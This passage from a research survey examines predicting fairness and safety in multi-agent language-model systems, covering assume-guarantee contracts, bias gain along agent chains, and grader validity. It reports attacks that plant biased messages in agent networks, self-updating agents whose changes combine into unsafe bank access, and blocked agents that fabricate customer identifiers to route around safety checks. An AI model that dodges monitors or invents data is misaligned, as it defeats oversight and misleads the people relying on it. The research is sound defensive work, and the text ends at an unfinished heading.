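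All the agents in a group were also copies of one model. Simulating a mixed group would require one table per model. This seems likely to work, because the magnet-like model of debates described earlier predicted the votes of mixed groups from responses measured in uniform ones, but nobody has yet tested it for the naming game. Some other models also behave differently from these four. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that two models formed no convention in its version of the game, while others agreed between 2 and 28 times faster than agents in the minimal naming game.

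Bias in these experiments means a tendency to favor one word over another, not unequal treatment of people, and Flint and colleagues make no claim about which word a group should choose. Their prompts give the words no context, so a model may respond differently in this game than in a conversation or a hiring decision. To predict a pipeline's bias, a developer would have to measure how its components respond to the messages they send one another.

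## Contracts that derive a system's behaviour from its components

Like agents that exchange free text, ordinary programs can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. Software engineers can deal with this by giving each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. If each component's guarantees meet the assumptions of the components that receive its outputs, an engineer can prove properties of the whole system before connecting its parts.

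### A rule for connecting components

The method took shape in the early 1980s. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy (1981) specified processes that exchange messages by requiring each one's output to be correct for as long as its input has been correct. Cliff Jones (1983) dealt with programs that share memory and can overwrite each other's data. Each program relies on the others to make only certain changes, and limits its own changes in return. Amir Pnueli, who had earlier brought temporal logic into computer science to describe how programs behave over time, then gave the method a notation that is still in use:

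⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

This means that component M delivers the guarantee G whenever the assumption A holds. If A fails, M may do anything without breaking its contract. For the résumé reader and the ranker, the assume-guarantee rule is as follows:

- ⟨A₁⟩ reader ⟨G₁⟩
- ⟨A₂⟩ ranker ⟨G₂⟩
- G₁ implies A₂
- Therefore ⟨A₁⟩ reader, then ranker ⟨G₂⟩

The third line is where fairness can get lost. Suppose that 160 As and 40 Bs are qualified for a job, and that the reader sometimes drops a degree from a profile. The ranker scores each profile separately. In both groups it shortlists half of the qualified people whose profiles are complete, and nobody whose degree is missing. If the reader drops the degrees of a share e_A of the qualified As and e_B of the qualified Bs, the gap in shortlisting rates is

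0.5 × |e_A − e_B|

To guarantee a gap of at most 1 percentage point, the ranker's vendor has to assume that the reader's two error rates differ by at most 2 points. Whether the reader's contract implies this depends on its wording.

| Reader's guarantee about qualified applicants | Worst case | Largest gap | Implies the ranker's assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4% errors overall | 0% of As, 20% of Bs | 10 points | No |
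| At most 4% errors in each group | 0% and 4% | 2 points | No |
| At most 4% in each group, at most 2 points apart | 2% and 4% | 1 point | Yes |

In the first row, 4% of 200 people is eight errors, and all eight may fall on the 40 Bs. Both vendors could have tested their products honestly and met their own targets, but anyone comparing the two contracts can see the mismatch without testing the combined system.

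The comparison covers only what is in the contracts. If the reader also garbles job titles and the ranker's vendor made no assumption about them, the pipeline will satisfy the rule but may still be unfair.

### When two agents depend on each other

In a debate, each agent reads the other's messages, so the two contracts depend on each other. Suppose each agent guarantees that its messages never mention race, assuming that the messages it receives never do. These contracts don't ensure that the agents will avoid mentioning race, because two agents that mention it in every message also satisfy both contracts. Each agent's assumption is then false, so its guarantee doesn't apply.

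The reasoning becomes valid if the contracts refer to time, as Misra and Chandy's specifications did. Each agent guarantees that its next message won't mention race if no earlier message has. The first message doesn't mention race because no message came before it, the second doesn't because the first didn't, and so on.

This argument by induction works for safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but not for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. For example, if two agents each guarantee to announce a decision once the other has announced one, both can wait forever without breaking their contracts.

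### Contracts that hold most of the time

Language models rarely meet a requirement every time, so their contracts have to allow for failures. Suppose that the reader breaks its guarantee in 1% of cases and the ranker in 2%. The system can fail only when at least one of them does, so

Pr(system fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03

This is the union bound, and it doesn't require the failures to be independent. If the failures never coincide, at least one component fails in 3% of cases. If they are independent, the figure is 2.98%, and if the ranker also fails whenever the reader does, it is 2%.

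The bound applies to applicants overall, so the failures could be concentrated in one group. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, an overall failure rate of 3% could mean 30% for group B and zero for everyone else. But if both components meet their limits of 1% and 2% within each group, the system fails for at most 3% of either group, so the two groups' failure rates can't differ by more than 3 points.

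*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes probabilistic contracts for a single agent. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three residents. The first layer of software checks the robot's plan against the instructions and the rules, the second checks that conditions in the building allow the robot to act, and the third limits the robot's speed and force as it moves. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If each layer works 99% of the time, the union bound implies that the whole system works at least 97% of the time.

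They also offer a tighter bound for cases where the probability that two layers fail together is known, but the formula is wrong because it omits a correction for all three layers failing at once. It adds the joint probability for each pair of layers to the 97%. If all three layers fail in the same 1% of cases, each of the three pairs has a joint probability of 1%, so the formula gives 97% + 3% = 100%, while the true figure is 99%. Simultaneous failures are plausible when the layers use the same language model, a risk that Bensalem and colleagues discuss.

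Their simple bound and exact formulas are sound, but someone has to estimate the failure rates. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent samples don't apply. Replacing the language model also means measuring every rate again.

### Secure components in an insecure system

A system can violate some requirements even when each of its components meets them. Daryl McCullough showed this in the late 1980s for the security requirement that people who see only a system's public outputs can learn nothing about its secret inputs. Recent work on AI agents still cites his result.

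A simplified version of the example has two components. Each sends a random number of secret messages, counts all the secret messages it sends or receives, and publicly announces whether the total is odd or even. An outsider who sees one component announce "odd" learns nothing about its secret inputs, because the random messages could have made the total odd whatever those inputs were.

Now suppose the two components send their secret messages to each other, and the first also receives secret messages from outside. Both count the messages they exchange, so their totals differ by the number of messages from outside. If one announces "odd" and the other "even", the outsider knows that at least one secret message has arrived from outside.

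Security can carry over from components to systems if the components meet a stricter requirement, which McCullough called restrictiveness. The ordinary requirement was too weak because it covered only what each component reveals by itself, not what an outsider can learn by comparing two of them.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later named the wider class of such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a system has the property if all its runs are in the set. "No profile is missing a degree" is an ordinary property, since one bad run proves a violation. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so checking it can require looking at several runs together. Secrecy is a hyperproperty because checking it requires comparing runs with different secret inputs.

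Fairness is also a hyperproperty, because group fairness compares rates over many runs and individual fairness compares the results for two people. This is why the triage teams couldn't see their own racial gap by looking at a single case.

The distinction matters when a vendor updates a component. If the new version can produce only some of the runs that the old version could, it keeps every ordinary property of the old one but may not keep its hyperproperties. For example, an approver might toss a coin between two equally good candidates before an update and always pick the one listed first afterwards. A monitor that judges one run at a time would raise no alarm, because every decision the approver now makes was possible before, but the candidates' chances have gone from 50% each to 100% and 0%.

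Verification tools can handle many hyperproperties by treating two copies of a system as one larger system. One copy processes the first person's case, the other processes the second person's, and the tool checks a condition on the pair of results, such as whether they are close. This condition is an ordinary property of the larger system.

### A contract for similar people

To carry individual fairness through a pipeline, each contract has to limit how far apart a component's outputs can be for a given distance between its inputs. Let D(u, v) be the distance between two applicants, x and y their profiles, s and t their scores, and p_u and p_v their chances of an invitation. The three contracts could be

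- Reader: d(x, y) ≤ L₁ × D(u, v)
- Ranker: |s − t| ≤ L₂ × d(x, y)
- Approver: |p_u − p_v| ≤ L₃ × |s − t|

where d is a distance between profiles and each L is the largest factor by which the component can stretch a difference. Substituting each line into the next gives

|p_u − p_v| ≤ L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × D(u, v)

The components' factors multiply. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and the factors are 2, 1.5 and 2, their profiles can be 0.10 apart, their scores 0.15 and their chances of an invitation 0.30. The pipeline is guaranteed to be individually fair if the product of the factors is at most 1, so a component with a factor of 2 needs another with a factor of 0.5 or less to compensate.

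This is consistent with the theorem in *Fairness Through Awareness* that later steps preserve the fairness of an earlier one as long as they use only its output, because the theorem compares the probabilities of each possible output. If a reader always turns the same résumé into the same profile, any two different profiles are at the maximum distance of 1 by that measure, so the reader is fair in the theorem's sense only if it gives similar applicants identical profiles. Measuring the distance between the profiles themselves allows for small differences, but later components can then enlarge them.

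A strict cut-off makes any such contract useless. If the approver invites everyone who scores at least 0.60, candidates with scores of 0.599 and 0.601 have a 0 and 1 chance of an invitation, respectively. L₃ is therefore at least 500, and closer pairs of scores raise this bound without limit. If the chance of an invitation rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.9, L₃ is 2.

Components can also react to things that should not matter. Two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name are at distance zero, but a biased reader may still describe them differently. A contract can allow for this by adding a fixed amount b to the limit. For two components in a row, the limit becomes

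L₂ × L₁ × D(u, v) + L₂ × b₁ + b₂

The ranker's factor multiplies the reader's bias b₁ but not the ranker's own bias b₂. With the factors above, a difference of 0.02 between the profiles of a counterfactual pair can become 0.02 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.06 in their chances of an invitation, even if the ranker and the approver add no bias. When stretching factors exceed 1, the same amount of bias can therefore do more harm early in a chain than late.

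The formula also covers agents that revise their answers in rounds. If each round carries over at most a fraction a of the previous difference between two versions of a case and adds at most b, the total difference can never exceed b/(1 − a) when a is below 1. For b = 0.02 and a = 0.5, this bound is 0.04. When a is 1 or more, the bound keeps growing with the number of rounds.

All these limits describe the worst case. The pair of people the reader separates most may not be the pair the ranker separates most, so the real difference is often smaller than the limit. Ten components with a factor of 1.2 each could together enlarge a difference sixfold, or not at all. A pipeline is individually fair if the product of its factors is at most 1, but it may also be fair if the product is higher.

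The ranker in this calculation scores each profile separately. If a ranker instead compares candidates, its contract also has to limit how much the other people in the pool affect each candidate's result. Otherwise, the contract will allow equally qualified employees' promotions to depend on their teammates, as in the earlier example.

The largest practical obstacle is defining the distance d. Bensalem and colleagues want "robust contracts", whose guarantees weaken in proportion to how far their assumptions are violated, and the factors above would have that effect. But they note that nobody has yet defined a suitable distance between the meanings of the texts that language models handle. Counting changed letters would not work, since it would put "led a project" close to "helped with a project".

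### Two impossibility theorems

Two papers from 2026 seem to undermine the whole approach. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes agents by their capabilities and by rules under which some capabilities unlock others. In the counterexample, which needs only three capabilities, two agents that are each safe alone form an unsafe pair. One agent has the first capability, the other has the second, and together these unlock the third, which is forbidden.

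In a hiring system, for example, one agent might be able to look up applicants' postcodes, while another has a table of the ethnic make-up of each postcode. Together they could estimate an applicant's ethnicity, which neither could do alone.

Rules that require several capabilities at once are common. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 examples from two public collections of agent tasks. That figure measures how often capabilities combine, not how often the result is harmful.

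Better component design can sometimes fix the problem, although Spera concludes that it cannot. The proof assumes that agents who work together pool all their capabilities. If the first agent's contract guarantees that it never passes on postcodes, and its developer builds it that way, the pair can't estimate anyone's ethnicity. Spera also proves that software can correctly check pooled capabilities by listing everything they unlock together and looking for forbidden items. The check takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list.

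Safety in this sense is also simpler than fairness, because a safe set of capabilities always stays safe when one is removed. Removing a component from a fair pipeline can make it unfair if that component was cancelling bias in the rest of the pipeline, as the feature-selection step did in a credit pipeline.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a more general model, in which agents run programs and send one another numbers. A sender of type k sends the number k and stops. A receiver of type k runs a dangerous program if it receives k, and otherwise stops. All of these agents are safe in isolation, which here means alone and with no incoming messages. A sender and a receiver together are unsafe exactly when their types match.

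No list of approved agents can correctly separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows both pairs must include all four agents. But that list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe.

The theorem rules out a list that approves every safe pair and no unsafe one. A cautious list is still possible, but it would exclude every receiver, because each has some message that can trigger it, and so it would reject some harmless pairs.

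Contracts classify these pairs correctly without that drawback. Sender 1 guarantees it sends only the number 1, and receiver 2 assumes it never gets the number 2. The guarantee implies the assumption, so the pair passes. Sender 1's guarantee doesn't imply receiver 1's assumption, so that pair fails. Testing these agents without messages misses the danger, just as testing naming-game agents with empty memories missed their bias.

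Another of Franco and Gershenson's constructions is harder to cover with a contract. Two agents each run only harmless programs, whatever messages they receive, but when the second agent's program processes the first one's output, the combination does exactly what the dangerous program would do. A contract that only lists forbidden programs would allow this, so the contract would also have to restrict where each agent's data may come from. A monitor with access to every agent's messages could look for such combinations, but the agents may belong to different companies.

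Safety is decidable in Franco and Gershenson's model, despite the paper's title, when memory, numbers and running time are all limited, as in any real computer. But checking it is difficult because there are so many possible states. If each agent remembers four numbers between 0 and 10, their formula gives up to 28,561 states for one agent and about 816 million for two. They prove that a system can be extremely hard to check even when every agent is a small table that a tester could examine completely.

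Both papers therefore show that pass-fail checks on individual agents are not enough when the checks ignore what the agents send each other. Neither refutes the assume-guarantee rule, because the rule requires a condition on that exchange.

### Safe updates that fail together

These counterexamples are artificial, but similar failures occur in working agents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied agents that update their own memory, instructions, skills and tools as they gain experience. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Each update is harmless by itself, but together they give Bob access to the new account.

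Researchers tested an agent with neither of two updates, with each update alone, and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates but safe in the other three versions.

| Benchmark | Unsafe pairs of updates | Unsafe triples of updates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

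In the 18 failures in the last column, every update was safe alone and in every pair, so testing all pairs would have missed them. The rates vary too much between benchmarks to serve as an estimate for other systems, and all the experiments used one language model. Zhang and colleagues introduced a monitor that checks combinations of updates as the agent uses them. It reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% while checking 20% to 34% of the agent's proposed actions.

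### Contracts for language-model agents

The most developed contracts for such agents govern their use of tools. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each tool call before it takes effect. A contract might forbid an agent from issuing a refund before someone approves it, or from refunding more than $42. ContrAgent translates each contract into a small automaton that tracks the sequence of calls, so the same sequence always gets the same verdict.

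On simulated customer-service tasks in seven domains, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden requests the agent handled correctly from 32% to 98%, while the share of permitted tasks it completed hardly changed, from 91% to 90%. A second language model that judged every call also reached 98% on forbidden requests, but it blocked so many other calls that the agent completed only 24% of permitted tasks.

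ContrAgent's reports also distinguish a failed assumption from a broken guarantee. In a hiring pipeline with several vendors, this could help show whether the ranker malfunctioned or received profiles that its contract did not cover.

But ContrAgent checks one sequence of calls at a time, so it can't express the requirement that two similar applicants have similar chances. It could enforce part of this requirement indirectly, for example by blocking any call that passes a field labelled "race" to the ranker. No decision would then depend on that field, but decisions could still depend on names, postcodes or other clues to race. Xiao and colleagues leave contracts that span several agents to future work.

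Blocking bad actions also doesn't guarantee a good result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. In one of them, software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents tried other routes, such as inventing customer identifiers. That study used two small models, and nobody has replicated its exact figures.

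Only two of the 38 studies verify systems with several agents, and both first merge the agents into a single automaton. Dantas and colleagues propose contracts between agents as a direction for research. They also compare seven existing tools by the kinds of safety they cover. The categories include the order of an agent's actions, its handling of personal data and its resistance to attacks, but not fairness. The three layers that Bensalem and colleagues propose don't cover fairness either, because none compares how the robot treats two people. A contract for fairness may exist elsewhere, because a later check found 11 relevant papers that the review's search had missed.

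Anyone who writes such a contract will have to check its meaning carefully. In a test that the review cites, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. If a fairness requirement is mistranslated, a verifier can correctly prove that a pipeline satisfies the formal version, though the pipeline may still violate the intended requirement.

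## Component tests designed to predict the composed system

In the cases so far, a developer could test a component carefully and still learn little about the system, because the test left out something the component would encounter there. The following table compares the usual test with a measurement that would have predicted the system's behavior better.

| Case | Usual component test | Measurement with more predictive value |
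|---|---|---|
| Two advertisers, one ad slot | Does each advertiser bid alike on similar people? | Both advertisers' bids on the same people, plus the tie-breaking rule |
| Hiring in stages | Pass rates when everyone takes each test | Pass rates among people who passed the previous stage |
| Recommender | Is the ranking by each score fair? | All the scores for the same items |
| Search component and language model | Bias of answers without documents | Answers to documents with known biases |
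| Chain of agents | First answer, with no earlier messages | Answers after reading a slightly biased message |
| Panel | Accuracy gap of each member alone | Each member's reaction to the others' votes |
| Triage team | Accuracy on one version of each patient | Decisions on paired versions |
| Résumé writer and screener | Does the screener treat men and women alike? | Scores for hand-written and model-written versions of one résumé |
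| Many employers, one screener | Error rate | Which applicants each employer's screener rejects |
| Population choosing a word | First choice with an empty memory | Choices after each possible history, simulated at the planned group size |

Existing kinds of test are enough for the advertisers, hiring stages and recommender, provided the tests cover the same people or items and someone can combine the results. For agents that read one another's messages, the tester also has to measure how each agent reacts to those messages. Language models suit such tests better than people, who may behave differently in a laboratory. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), which is about what one must measure in a single agent to predict how information spreads through a network, points out that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same in a test as in a population.

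### Own bias and gain

Two numbers give a first description of how an agent reacts. Its own bias is the bias of its output when the incoming messages are neutral, and its gain is the change in its output for each unit of bias in its input:

next bias = own bias + gain × incoming bias

Bias here can be any signed difference, such as a man's chance of an invitation minus a woman's in a counterfactual pair. The linear relation between a retriever's bias and the bias of the final answers used differences of this kind.

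Suppose that four agents in a chain each have an own bias of 0.02, and that the first receives neutral input.

| Agent | Bias with a gain of 0.5 | Bias with a gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Second | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| Third | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| Fourth | 0.038 | 0.107 |

An auditor who tested each agent with neutral input would measure a bias of 0.02 every time in both chains. But the accumulated bias stays below 0.04 at any length in the chain with a gain of 0.5, while it would reach 0.52 by a tenth agent in the chain with a gain of 1.2.

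The gain also determines which agent to repair first. With a gain of 0.5, removing the last agent's own bias lowers the final figure by 0.02, while removing the first agent's lowers it by only 0.0025. With a gain of 1.2, removing the first agent's bias lowers the figure by 0.035, compared with 0.02 for the last agent's. Small errors in measuring the gain can change the forecast considerably. If a tester measures the gain as 1.0, plus or minus 0.2, the forecast for the fourth agent ranges from 0.059 to 0.107.

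The model roughly fits the chain of GPT-4o-mini agents that Li and colleagues tested. The average Gini coefficient rose from 0.099 to 0.143 at the first handoff. If every agent's own bias is 0.099, the gain is 0.044/0.099, or about 0.44. The model then predicts 0.163 for the third agent and 0.171 for the fourth, compared with measured values of 0.142 and 0.163. A gain below 1 would also explain why so much of the increase occurred at the first handoff. However, the fit may be partly luck, because the Gini coefficient doesn't show the direction of bias and these agents read all the earlier reasons, not just the latest.

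### Replacing one agent's message

An ordinary run isn't enough to measure the gain, since two agents may lean the same way because one influenced the other or because both reacted to the same case. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by replacing an agent's message with a biased one written in advance and comparing the later decisions with those from a run without the replacement. Planting a bias through an agent's instructions, as Wu and colleagues did, gives less control because the model still writes the message.

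Each network had five copies of one model, and the team tried five models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The agents answered yes or no to one of three questions: whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, or whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Each question came with 1,000 real cases, half about men and half about women. The planted message was yes for every man and no for every woman, with a crude stereotype as the reason.

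The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the three tasks.

| Topology | Who reads whom | Who decides | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Every agent reads the other four | Majority vote | Few with one to three planted messages, 12% with four |
| Mesh | Every agent reads three others | Majority vote | Few with one to three, 10% with four |
| Star | A central agent exchanges messages with four outer ones | Central agent | 27% of outer agents' decisions after a message from the centre; almost none of the centre's after one to three from outer agents, 13.5% after four |
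| Chain | Each agent reads the one before | Last agent | 25% at the second agent after a message from the first, 32% at the third after one from the second |
| Cycle | A chain whose last agent reports back to the first | First agent | 28% of final decisions after a message from the fourth agent, 14% after one from the fifth |

An agent's decision divergence, D, is the share of cases in which its decision differs between the two runs. Some changes move towards the planted answer (D⁺) and others away from it (D⁻). Bias adoption is the difference:

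D = D⁺ + D⁻

BA = D⁺ − D⁻

If an agent changes 25 of 100 decisions, 20 towards the planted answer and 5 away from it, its divergence is 0.25 and its bias adoption is 0.15.

Chataigner and colleagues don't calculate a gain, but it can be calculated from bias adoption (BA). With equal numbers of men and women, the gap between their rates of "yes" changes by 2 × BA, or 0.30 in this example. The planted messages have a gap of 1. If the original messages had a gap of 0.04, the input gap changed by 0.96, so the gain is 0.30/0.96, or about 0.31.

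The models reacted differently to the planted bias. Qwen3-8B adopted it. In the chain and the cycle, Gemma-4-12B changed many decisions, but about equally in both directions, which implies a gain near zero. Gemma-4-26B moved away from the planted answers in those two networks, so its gain was negative.

Two controls make these results easier to trust. In the first, random planted messages also changed many of Qwen3-8B's decisions but rarely led it to adopt the bias, so the biased content must have steered the model. The second compared ordinary runs, which had no planted messages, with one another. Between 16% and 39% of Qwen3.5-9B's decisions in the chain and the cycle differed between these runs, and planted messages had no measurable further effect.

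A gain measured on one task may not hold for another. In the chain, planted messages changed at most 15% of Qwen3-8B's decisions about income, but up to 41% of those about reoffending and 44% of those about hospital patients.

### Where a single gain misleads

The formula assumes that doubling the incoming bias doubles its effect, which is false wherever a component has a threshold. An approver with a strict cut-off at 0.60 has a gain of zero for candidates near 0.80 and a very large gain for candidates near 0.60. The star network also behaved as if it had a threshold. A tester who replaced the messages of one, two or three outer agents would conclude that the central agent ignores them, and would not expect replacing a fourth agent's messages to have an effect.

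Feedback is harder to handle, because the same gain applies repeatedly and chance events at the start can decide the outcome. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs, following the design of a well-known experiment with people. When the agents could see how often others had recommended each song, their choices became extreme and increasingly unrelated to the songs' appeal. The agents followed the crowd far more than people do, and their cascades were less likely to correct themselves. The collective choices were also unpredictable, so a tester should forecast a range of results over many runs of such a system instead of one figure.

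The third difficulty is that free-text messages carry more than a decision. In the cycle, the fifth agent reports directly to the first, yet a planted message from the fifth had half the effect of one from the fourth. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the first agent could recognize and resist an openly sexist message, but not the same bias once the fifth agent had paraphrased it. The agents' explanations fit this account. After reading planted messages, the agents treated a woman's education and capital gains as insufficient evidence of a high income but accepted weaker evidence for a man. Some explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender and still reversed their decision. A test that uses only crude messages may therefore underestimate the gain for subtle ones.

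The gain depends on the combination of model, prompt and task. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agents more than doubled an existing stereotype when they cooperated or debated, but slightly reduced it over time when they competed. Qwen 2.5 7B agents amplified stereotypes most when they competed.

### Changed decisions behind a stable fairness score

Chataigner and colleagues also measured equal opportunity in the final decisions. For Qwen3-8B, planted messages widened the gap between men and women by up to 0.70 in the chain and 0.61 in the cycle. For Gemma-4-12B in the chain, the gap hardly changed, although up to 20% of the final decisions changed when a message was planted just before the last agent.

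Suppose that 70 of 100 qualified men and 70 of 100 qualified women receive a yes. A planted message then turns ten yeses into noes and ten noes into yeses in each group. Both rates are still 70%, but 40 of the 200 people have a different result.

The team's scoring method can hide more changes. Like the absolute gaps that Madigan and colleagues recorded, the score can't show when a bias reverses direction. It also averages changes over three tasks, so opposite changes can cancel. Gemma-4-12B's bias adoption was close to zero in the chain, so most of its hidden changes probably did offset one another. An applicant who lost a job because of one of those changes would still have reason to complain.

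### From component tests to a registered prediction

These measurements suggest a procedure for a pipeline such as the three-part hiring system:

1. Define the bias, the baseline and the largest acceptable gap.
2. Run the upstream components on counterfactual pairs and save their messages, including the disagreements and errors that a clean test set would leave out.
3. Measure each component's own bias by giving it both versions of a case with the same neutral message. Run some identical cases twice to see how often its decisions change by chance.
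4. Measure its gain by replacing incoming messages with mildly and strongly biased ones, both open and subtle. Use random messages as a control, and replace several messages at once if the component reads several.
5. Keep the result for every person, so that the effects of voting rules and successive tests can be calculated.
6. Combine the results with the formula above, or with a simulation if the system has thresholds or feedback.
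7. Write down the predicted gap, its margin of error and the result that would refute the prediction. Give a dated copy to someone outside the team before anyone runs the assembled system.

Suppose the reader adds a bias of 0.02, the ranker adds 0.01 and has a gain of 0.8, and the approver adds none and has a gain of 1.1. The gap should be 0.02 after the reader, 0.026 after the ranker and 0.029 after the approver. If the assembled system has a gap of 0.10 on new cases, the components interact in a way that the tests missed, and the tester can find out where by replacing one message at a time.

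Registering the prediction stops the tester from choosing afterwards whichever baseline makes the result look best.

The final run also needs enough counterfactual pairs to refute the prediction. If 5% of pairs receive different decisions, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.05/n) for n pairs. That is 2.2 percentage points with 100 pairs and 0.7 with 1,000, so 100 pairs would be too few to distinguish a gap of 2.9 points from zero.

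### When a component changes

Companies often replace models and edit prompts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool effectively means testing a different agent. They advise testers to rephrase prompts without changing the meaning, to see whether the system's behaviour depends on the wording.

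A changed component always needs retesting, and so does any component that reads its output, because that component's gain was measured on the old version's messages. If both sets of results stay within their earlier margins of error, the old prediction still holds, and a short run of the assembled system can confirm it.

Some changes justify an immediate full retest. These include a new topology, new access to data such as the original résumés, and a new underlying model that several components share, since their errors may change together. A full retest also makes sense when a component's gain rises to around 1 or more, where small errors grow along the chain, or when the last registered prediction failed.

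### Cost and closed models

Message replacement takes a lot of computing time when a tester runs every network in full. Chataigner and colleagues tested 30 arrangements of planted messages and five networks without planted messages, each five times on 3,000 cases, for a total of 525,000 system runs per model. A single pass through the 3,000 cases with the fully connected network and Gemma-4-12B took about 1.1 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

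Testing a component with saved messages takes less computation than running a whole pipeline because only one agent has to run. The difference grows with the number of products on the market. Ten readers, ten rankers and ten approvers can form 1,000 pipelines but need only 30 component tests. If an agent's gain depends on which product wrote the message, the tester has to try every reader with every ranker and every ranker with every approver, which makes 200 pairs, a fifth of the number of pipelines.

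A tester can replace messages without access to a model's internal workings, as long as the vendor's software lets the buyer edit what each agent reads. If the product hides its handoffs, the buyer could ask the vendor to run the tests on the buyer's own cases, but would have to trust the results.

Closed models also make some measurements less precise. Flint and colleagues read a model's probabilities directly, which many commercial services don't allow. Customers of those services have to estimate a probability from written answers, and 100 answers give a standard error of 5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. The vendor may also update the model without notice, so a customer should regularly rerun a small fixed set of cases to check that the measured gain still applies.

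### Errors in the grader

Yes-or-no decisions are easy to count, but someone has to judge whether text output is biased. Developers often give this job to another language model. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders.

Without this correction, agreement can mean very little. Suppose that two graders each flag 10% of answers at random. They will agree on 82% of answers (0.9² + 0.1²) without having detected anything. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for two graders, is

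κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For these graders it is zero. Even if they agreed on 90% of answers, it would be only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 on a similar scale for scoring bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. These thresholds are conventions, but many automated graders fall well short of them. In one study that Caban cites, two human graders reached 0.835 with each other. Against human judgments, a GPT-4o-mini grader reached 0.567, a panel of three models 0.432, and a keyword-search rule 0.049.

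Agreement between repeated verdicts isn't enough either, because a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, even when that verdict is wrong. In Caban's example, a rule that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris" always accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is."

Caban also argues that errors in an evaluation multiply. If the test cases retain 70% of the valid signal, simulated users 80% and the grader 75%, at most 42% remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, and it assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, which is unlikely if one company's models write the cases, play the users and grade the answers.

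In fairness tests, the most serious errors are those that differ between groups. Caban cites a study of simulated customers whose results differed from those of real customers by 11.7% for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Similarly, a grader that wrongly flags 10% of fair answers about one group and 4% about another produces a false gap of 6 points in a system that has none. Testers should therefore give the grader counterfactual pairs too, and periodically check its verdicts against those of people.

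### How accurate have predictions been?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, presents a model that predicts how well teams of agents perform, but not how biased they are. The study tested 260 combinations of language model, task and team design, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks ranging from financial analysis to software engineering. Teams did anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent.

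The formula explains about 37% of the variation in success among combinations not used to fit it. Replacing the general score of model ability with each model's average success when working alone raises this to 41%. But a much simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full formula's 16 additional parameters, including measures of communication and of how errors spread, add about one percentage point.

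The formula was weak at predicting the success rate on an entirely new kind of task, but much better at choosing a design. It picked the best of the five designs for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 54% for a formula based on model ability alone and 20% for random guessing. If bias behaves similarly, a tester may be able to predict that a star will be less biased than a chain, but not by how much.

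*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) tests something closer to the gain model. It represents an agent's behaviour as a point on a map and measures how far each added component, such as document retrieval or a planning step, moves that point. It then adds the movements for two components to predict the effect of using both. Across 60 combinations of components and language models, the median cosine between predicted and measured movements was 0.90, where 1 means the same direction, and their lengths were nearly equal. Two movements of equal length with a cosine of 0.90 still differ by about 45% of their length. The prediction was worst for replanning combined with extra reasoning, where the measured movement was about a quarter shorter than predicted. The test also combined components within one agent, rather than separate agents that argue with each other.

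Another option is to test a small team before building a large one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fits a two-parameter formula to a small pilot and uses it to estimate how many agents in a larger team contribute independent evidence. One parameter indicates whether additional agents keep adding evidence or the team has reached a ceiling. For a hiring panel, this could show whether a tenth reviewer would add independent evidence or repeat the mistakes of the first nine.

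None of these models predicts unequal treatment of people. The closest successes are narrower predictions, such as those for retrievers and for agents that choose between two words.

### The case for testing only the whole system

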